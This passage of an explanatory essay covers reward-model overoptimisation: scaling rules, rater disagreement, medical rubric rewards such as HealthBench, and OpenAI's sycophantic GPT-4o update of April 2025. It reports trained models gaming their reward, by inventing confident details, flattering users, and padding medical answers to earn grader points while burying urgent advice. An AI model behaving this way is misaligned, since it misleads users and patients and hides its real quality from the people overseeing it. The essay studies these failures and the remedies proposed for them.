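Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat answering a prompt as picking from many answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n random draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average when n is large, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. If only a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, and the policy may drift by at most K nats, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

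σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The rule also implies that each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra drift.

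### A tiny average error and a bad policy

A reward model can be nearly right on average and still lead to a bad policy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers to a prompt. The starting model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

Suppose the reward model scores the two common answers correctly but gives the rare one 2.4 instead of 0.4. Its average error is only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. With a penalty strength of β = 0.2, the best policy gives each answer a weight of its starting probability times exp(r/0.2):

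| Answer | True quality | Starting probability | Learned reward | Weight | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 49% | 0.9 | 44 | 1.3% |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 49% | 0.6 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Bad | 0.4 | 2% | 2.4 | 3,255 | 98.4% |

Average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.41. Requiring a smaller average error does not prevent this. If the bad answer had a starting probability of one in a million and the reward model overrated it by 4 points, the average error would be 0.000004, and the best policy would still choose that answer 98% of the time. In general, the policy can choose an answer with a small starting probability p most of the time if the reward model overrates it by somewhat more than β log(1/p). This adds only about pβ log(1/p) to the average error, an amount that approaches zero as p does. So for any fixed β, no average error above zero is small enough to guarantee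 a good policy.

This argument concerns the best policy for the learned reward, but real training may never find that policy. Reinforcement learning improves a model using answers the model produces, so an answer it gives once in a million attempts may never come up in training. One defence is to assume the lowest plausible reward for answers that the data barely cover. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and co-authors for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a cautious estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers.

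The protection a KL penalty offers depends on how rare the largest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if very large errors are not rare enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards without being any better than the starting model. Suppose the starting model has a one in a trillion chance of giving an answer that is overrated by a million points. A policy that gives such an answer once in every thousand replies, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 1,000 points on average, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found no sign of heavy tails. With light tails, their theory predicts that loosening the penalty improves true quality.

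A reward model's accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. If it scores the better of the two most likely answers 0.501 and the other 0.500, the ranking is correct, but the difference is so small that the algorithm barely changes the policy. A less accurate reward model can improve the policy faster if its scores for likely answers are further apart.

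### What trained models learn to exploit

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines which habits earn undeserved reward. Wang and colleagues trained small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models built on each family, and used two larger reward models for the gold score. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

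They then asked the models about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented studies and towns, and 300 ordinary factual questions:

| Model | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before reinforcement learning) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before reinforcement learning) | 95% | 21% |
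| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details almost every time, though they had often done so before this training. The Llama model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. These models invented less, but that is not evidence that they were more honest.

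Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not increase. The reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged the habit.

Fresh judgements can correct such faults, as they did for the endless volley in Pong. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the process four times, collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers and training a new reward model each time. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round. Keeping all earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the newest ones. For most versions of the method, gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the judgements here too, so the experiment does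 not capture human inconsistency. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the proxy score with the gold score for a random sample of answers and adding a penalty for undeserved reward. With the same expected penalty, checking 20% of answers worked better than checking 2% and penalising more heavily.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI explained the problem briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

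OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. They cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The update introduced an additional signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but its explanation of how the changes caused the problem was partly inference:

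| Subject | What OpenAI reported | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The changes as a whole | Each had looked beneficial on its own | Each may have contributed once they were combined |
| Main reward signal | The update added a new signal beside it | The changes weakened its influence, which had held sycophancy in check |
| User ratings | They can sometimes favour agreeable answers | They probably amplified the shift |
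| Memory of earlier chats | It made sycophancy worse in some cases | No general effect, for lack of evidence |

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 towards flattery. Any two of them leave the frank answer ahead by 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. Wang and colleagues' results fit OpenAI's explanation, since sycophancy did not grow in their models when the reward neither favoured nor penalised it, but they do not confirm it.

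Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test with a small number of users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related issues and had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward signal. A model that learns to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people will score better on both.

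Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the test had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

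OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, so it cannot show whether the user later regretted an impulsive decision that the assistant had encouraged.

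### Raters who disagree

Even careful raters disagree, and OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so the data usually didn't show where others would have disagreed. Most labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged prompts from OpenAI's customers. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of these labellers, researchers and customers, not human values in general.

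*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when a reward model is fitted to answers from people with different preferences and the data doesn't record who gave which answer. Its example is an assistant that advises school pupils on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Poorer users may need that information to afford university.

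Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point if the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises the average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives that answer an advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of leaving it out by e^13.9, or about a million. The 20% who benefit would almost never see the information, although each of them gains ten times as much from it as each of the other users loses.

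Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by how often each beats the others on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. (The proof assumes unlimited data with all pairs compared equally often.) The result can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

- A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
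- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, an average of 20%.

The reward model scores B highest, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, the model would have scored A highest. A's supporters could also make A score highest by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Raters can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

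More data would not solve the problem. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data. What a program can do is detect disagreement. Their distributional method gives each answer a range of scores, for instance a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

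Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An answer that some raters love and others hate receives a wide range.

They tested this on a public set of comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. To see how vulnerable a reward model was, they measured how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant:

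| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. This roughly halved the preference for harmful answers compared with ordinary training on both sets, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward models but did not train an assistant on them.

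The same caution might not help the poorer pupils. If we count missing the grant as a loss of 10 points for them, the worst result is −10 for leaving it out and −1 for mentioning it, so a cautious assistant mentions it. If we count hearing about it as a gain of 10 points, the worst result is 0 for leaving it out and −1 for mentioning it, so the assistant leaves it out. Both descriptions lead to the same comparisons, so somebody has to decide how to line up different people's scales.

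Another remedy is to tailor answers to different groups or users. Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that can be adapted to a particular group's preferences, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that a single default could not suit every user and that it was building a choice of personalities. The equilibrium methods from the cancer case can also represent conflicting majorities, but they count wins, so they too ignore how strongly a minority feels. Personal settings work best for matters of taste. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, a model tuned to one group can still affect everybody else, and someone must then decide whose preferences count.

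### Human ratings in current models

People still supply some of the training data for the leading assistants. In its July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could include comparisons, thumbs ratings or demonstrations. It also says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and its July report on Claude Opus 5 each have a section on crowd workers next to the one on training data. This suggests that paid workers still play a part, but it does not show how much of the models' behaviour comes from their comparisons.

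Wang and colleagues examined three openly documented model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The developers trained each series first on example answers, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. The share of answers with structured formatting, such as headings and lists, rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during the DPO stage and stayed flat afterwards. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, formatting accounted for about a third of the undeserved reward when both the language model and the reward model came from the Qwen family.

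## Medical answers graded against written criteria

A program can check some of the answers that language models give. A proof in a formal language either passes the proof checker or fails, and code either passes its tests or fails. For such tasks, the designer can write the reward in one line:

r(x, y) = 1 if answer y to question x passes the check, and 0 otherwise.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training on these "verifiable" rewards as especially effective in mathematics and programming. The reward is coarse, because a lucky guess earns as much as sound reasoning (*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026), but nobody has to infer it from people's behaviour.

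No program can check medical advice in this way. A parent who asks about a baby's fever needs an answer that is correct, clear and complete, and that puts the urgent part first. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly scored such answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. Experts or a language model write the rubric, a separate language model (the grader) judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

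### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test medical assistants. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for another implementation of the test, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which physicians wrote for the individual conversations. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and negative points mark things an answer should not do. The score is

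(points of all the criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points).

Suppose a list gives 10 points for telling the patient to go to hospital, 5 for explaining the warning signs, and −8 for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that tells the patient to go to hospital but also recommends the drug scores (10 − 8)/15, or 0.13. Without the drug, it would score 10/15, or 0.67. A single answer can score below zero, but HealthBench limits the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

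Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show a real list of criteria in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The list gives 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. Their own assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 out of the 25 points available, or −0.12. The call for help counts twice, which Knox and colleagues treat as a warning sign in their checks for driving rewards. Here the double counting is useful because it puts 20 points at stake, more than the 15 available for everything else.

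*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that physicians chose such weights without a transparent rationale. The criteria themselves are easier to verify than their weights. *Position* (2026) compares the criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later test built on clinicians' questions, with medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. A language model did much of the checking, with some manual verification.

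### How often graders and physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. This measure averages separate scores for met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. One that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgements but have a macro F1 of about 0.44.

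Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, but most of it depended on the individual case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

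Small disagreements over individual criteria can add up to a large difference in the total score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, yet their scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise from a test result, but not from a reward, which is computed for one answer at a time.

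### Training on criteria

Gunjal and colleagues were among the first to use lists of written criteria as rewards. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers. GPT-4o used these answers to write an average of 7.5 criteria per question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini graded them against these criteria, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

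They combined the criteria in two ways. The explicit method grades each criterion separately and computes

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights wⱼ were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit method, the grader reads the whole list and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

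One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The table applies their explicit weights to two invented answers:

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | "Give all 780", with working | "Give about 150", without working |
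|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | First half only | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the acidity calls for caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
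| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

A careful grader gives the unsafe answer 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 and the safe one 1.9/5.3 = 0.36. If the grader counts the half-met criterion as met, the unsafe answer's score rises to 2.4/5.3 = 0.45, which is higher than the safe answer's.

In the main experiment, the implicit method worked best. It improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on a 1-to-10 rating without criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than lists written for each question. In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

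| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without criteria | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria from a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria from physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria from a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

A model with access to good answers can therefore write criteria that work about as well as physicians' criteria. The weights seemed to matter little, since removing the labels only raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, perhaps because models are bad at predicting which mistakes to forbid.

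In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on the HealthBench test, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well with that grader. Models trained the same way on science questions improved by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which is better evidence because that test is multiple-choice with known answers.

Later methods produce better criteria. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two experts rated 99.3% of the criteria from a consensus procedure as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Training on the consensus criteria raised a small model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions by 32.68 points.

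### Criteria extracted from comparisons

Criteria can also be derived from comparisons between answers. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a language model receives two answers and the one people preferred, then proposes criteria that would explain the choice. The method condenses these criteria into a short list. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that combine text and images. It generates five candidate lists per pair and keeps those that lead a grader to the original choice.

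The weights can also be learned from comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) writes a criteria-based reward as w · φ, the form that Abbeel and Ng used for driving, but with a grader's verdicts as the features φ instead of speeds and distances. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fits the weights so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones by a clear margin, much as maximum margin planning did for taxi routes.

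A criterion can match people's choices without being the reason for them. If the preferred answer is both shorter and more accurate, "is short" and "is accurate" explain the choice equally well. More varied pairs can separate the two, and a person can delete the wrong one. Poor criteria can also make a reward model less accurate. In *C2* (2026), this happened when a reward model used lists of criteria it had written itself. Training on both helpful and misleading lists made the self-written lists useful.

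A fixed list of criteria can become outdated as the model changes, just as the early comparisons did in Pong. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore compares answers during training and adds criteria for new faults and strengths. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written lists alone.

### How models exploit the grader

Overoptimisation occurs with written criteria as well as in chat assistants. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the graders' verdicts. On medical answers generated before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

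At regular intervals in medical training, the panel reviewed the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak-grader model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its reward from the grader kept rising, so the reward did not show when to stop training.

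The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In the second, they credited claims that the answer only implied. In the third, they accepted discussion of a related topic in place of the required point. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

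In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader to observe when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make exploitation harder by hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step.

### How models exploit the list

A better grader doesn't help if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

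They attribute the decline to an imbalance in these lists, where 90% of the weight rewards an answer for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. They have not shown that this imbalance causes the decline, which would require training on lists with a different balance. HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things to include. This may be one reason why, as Inspect Evals reports, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 0.13, while the answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 used for comparison scored 0.49.

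*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Training a small model on medical criteria raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

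The incentive was visible before training in edits to 300 of the original model's answers. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. As with the grid-world rewards that experts wrote, an agent can collect the easy rewards and skip the rest, even though each value looks reasonable by itself.

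The proposed repair groups related criteria and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in a group. Suppose a group has three criteria worth 1 point each. Under a plain sum, meeting one adds 1 point. With grouping, the expected gain from meeting one is 3 points times the probability that the answer meets the other two. If the answer has an independent 20% chance of meeting each of those, the expected gain is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points. At 90%, it is 2.43 points. A model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria in a group it will probably fail.

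Regrouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' agreed criteria. Having the grader judge the whole list at once, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit method, recovered nearly 40%. The full method also cancels a group's credit when an answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the agreed criteria and 35.0 on the question-specific ones. Both scores were better than the plain sum's, but the score on the agreed criteria was still far below the original model's 54.1.

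Length alone did not explain the decline, because shortening the answers by 42% left their score on the agreed criteria unchanged. The problem also does not affect every task. In creative writing, graders who saw no criteria almost always preferred the trained model. Language models produced all these scores, so neither study shows how many of the longer medical answers would harm a patient.

### Whether the reward is still missing

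The argument that written criteria solve the problem is strongest where experts can state what a particular answer needs. Many physicians could agree that a clinician with a deteriorating patient should call for help first, even though none could write a formula for good medical advice. Each criterion can also be read, disputed and changed separately. When InstructGPT hedged about what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, Ouyang and colleagues could only suspect which of their instructions had caused it. With a list of criteria, they could have looked up which one awarded points for hedging.

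Specific criteria also catch mistakes that a general check misses. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. On questions that included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of summaries passed. On questions where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of summaries made such a claim. Among summaries that had passed the general check, 28% did. Developers can also correct a list of criteria before training begins, and *RubricArmor* (2026) automates these corrections.

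Some evidence suggests that this kind of expert input leads to good answers. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. OpenAI turns physicians' reviews of more than 700,000 answers into criteria for measuring its models. OpenAI does not say whether it also uses the criteria as rewards, so the comparison can't show how much they contributed to the model's answers.

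Written criteria may only move the problem, because somebody still has to anticipate which mistakes to forbid and decide whether several lesser points can make up for the lack of a clear referral. Comparisons can help set the weights, but the designer then needs a model of how people choose, which brings back all the difficulties of the earlier cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026) replaces HealthBench's sum with a threshold, which limits such trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

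The grader is also a learned judge, and how much it has to judge depends on how the criteria are worded. If the only criterion were "the answer is good", the grader would be doing the same job as an ordinary reward model. A criterion such as "Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" leaves little room for interpretation. Of the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on, three language models classified about 70% as matters of judgement rather than of fact or procedure, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, although the models often disagreed with one another. For criteria like these, the designer still depends on a learned model of what people want, but a physician can check a sample of the grader's verdicts criterion by criterion and find where it goes wrong.
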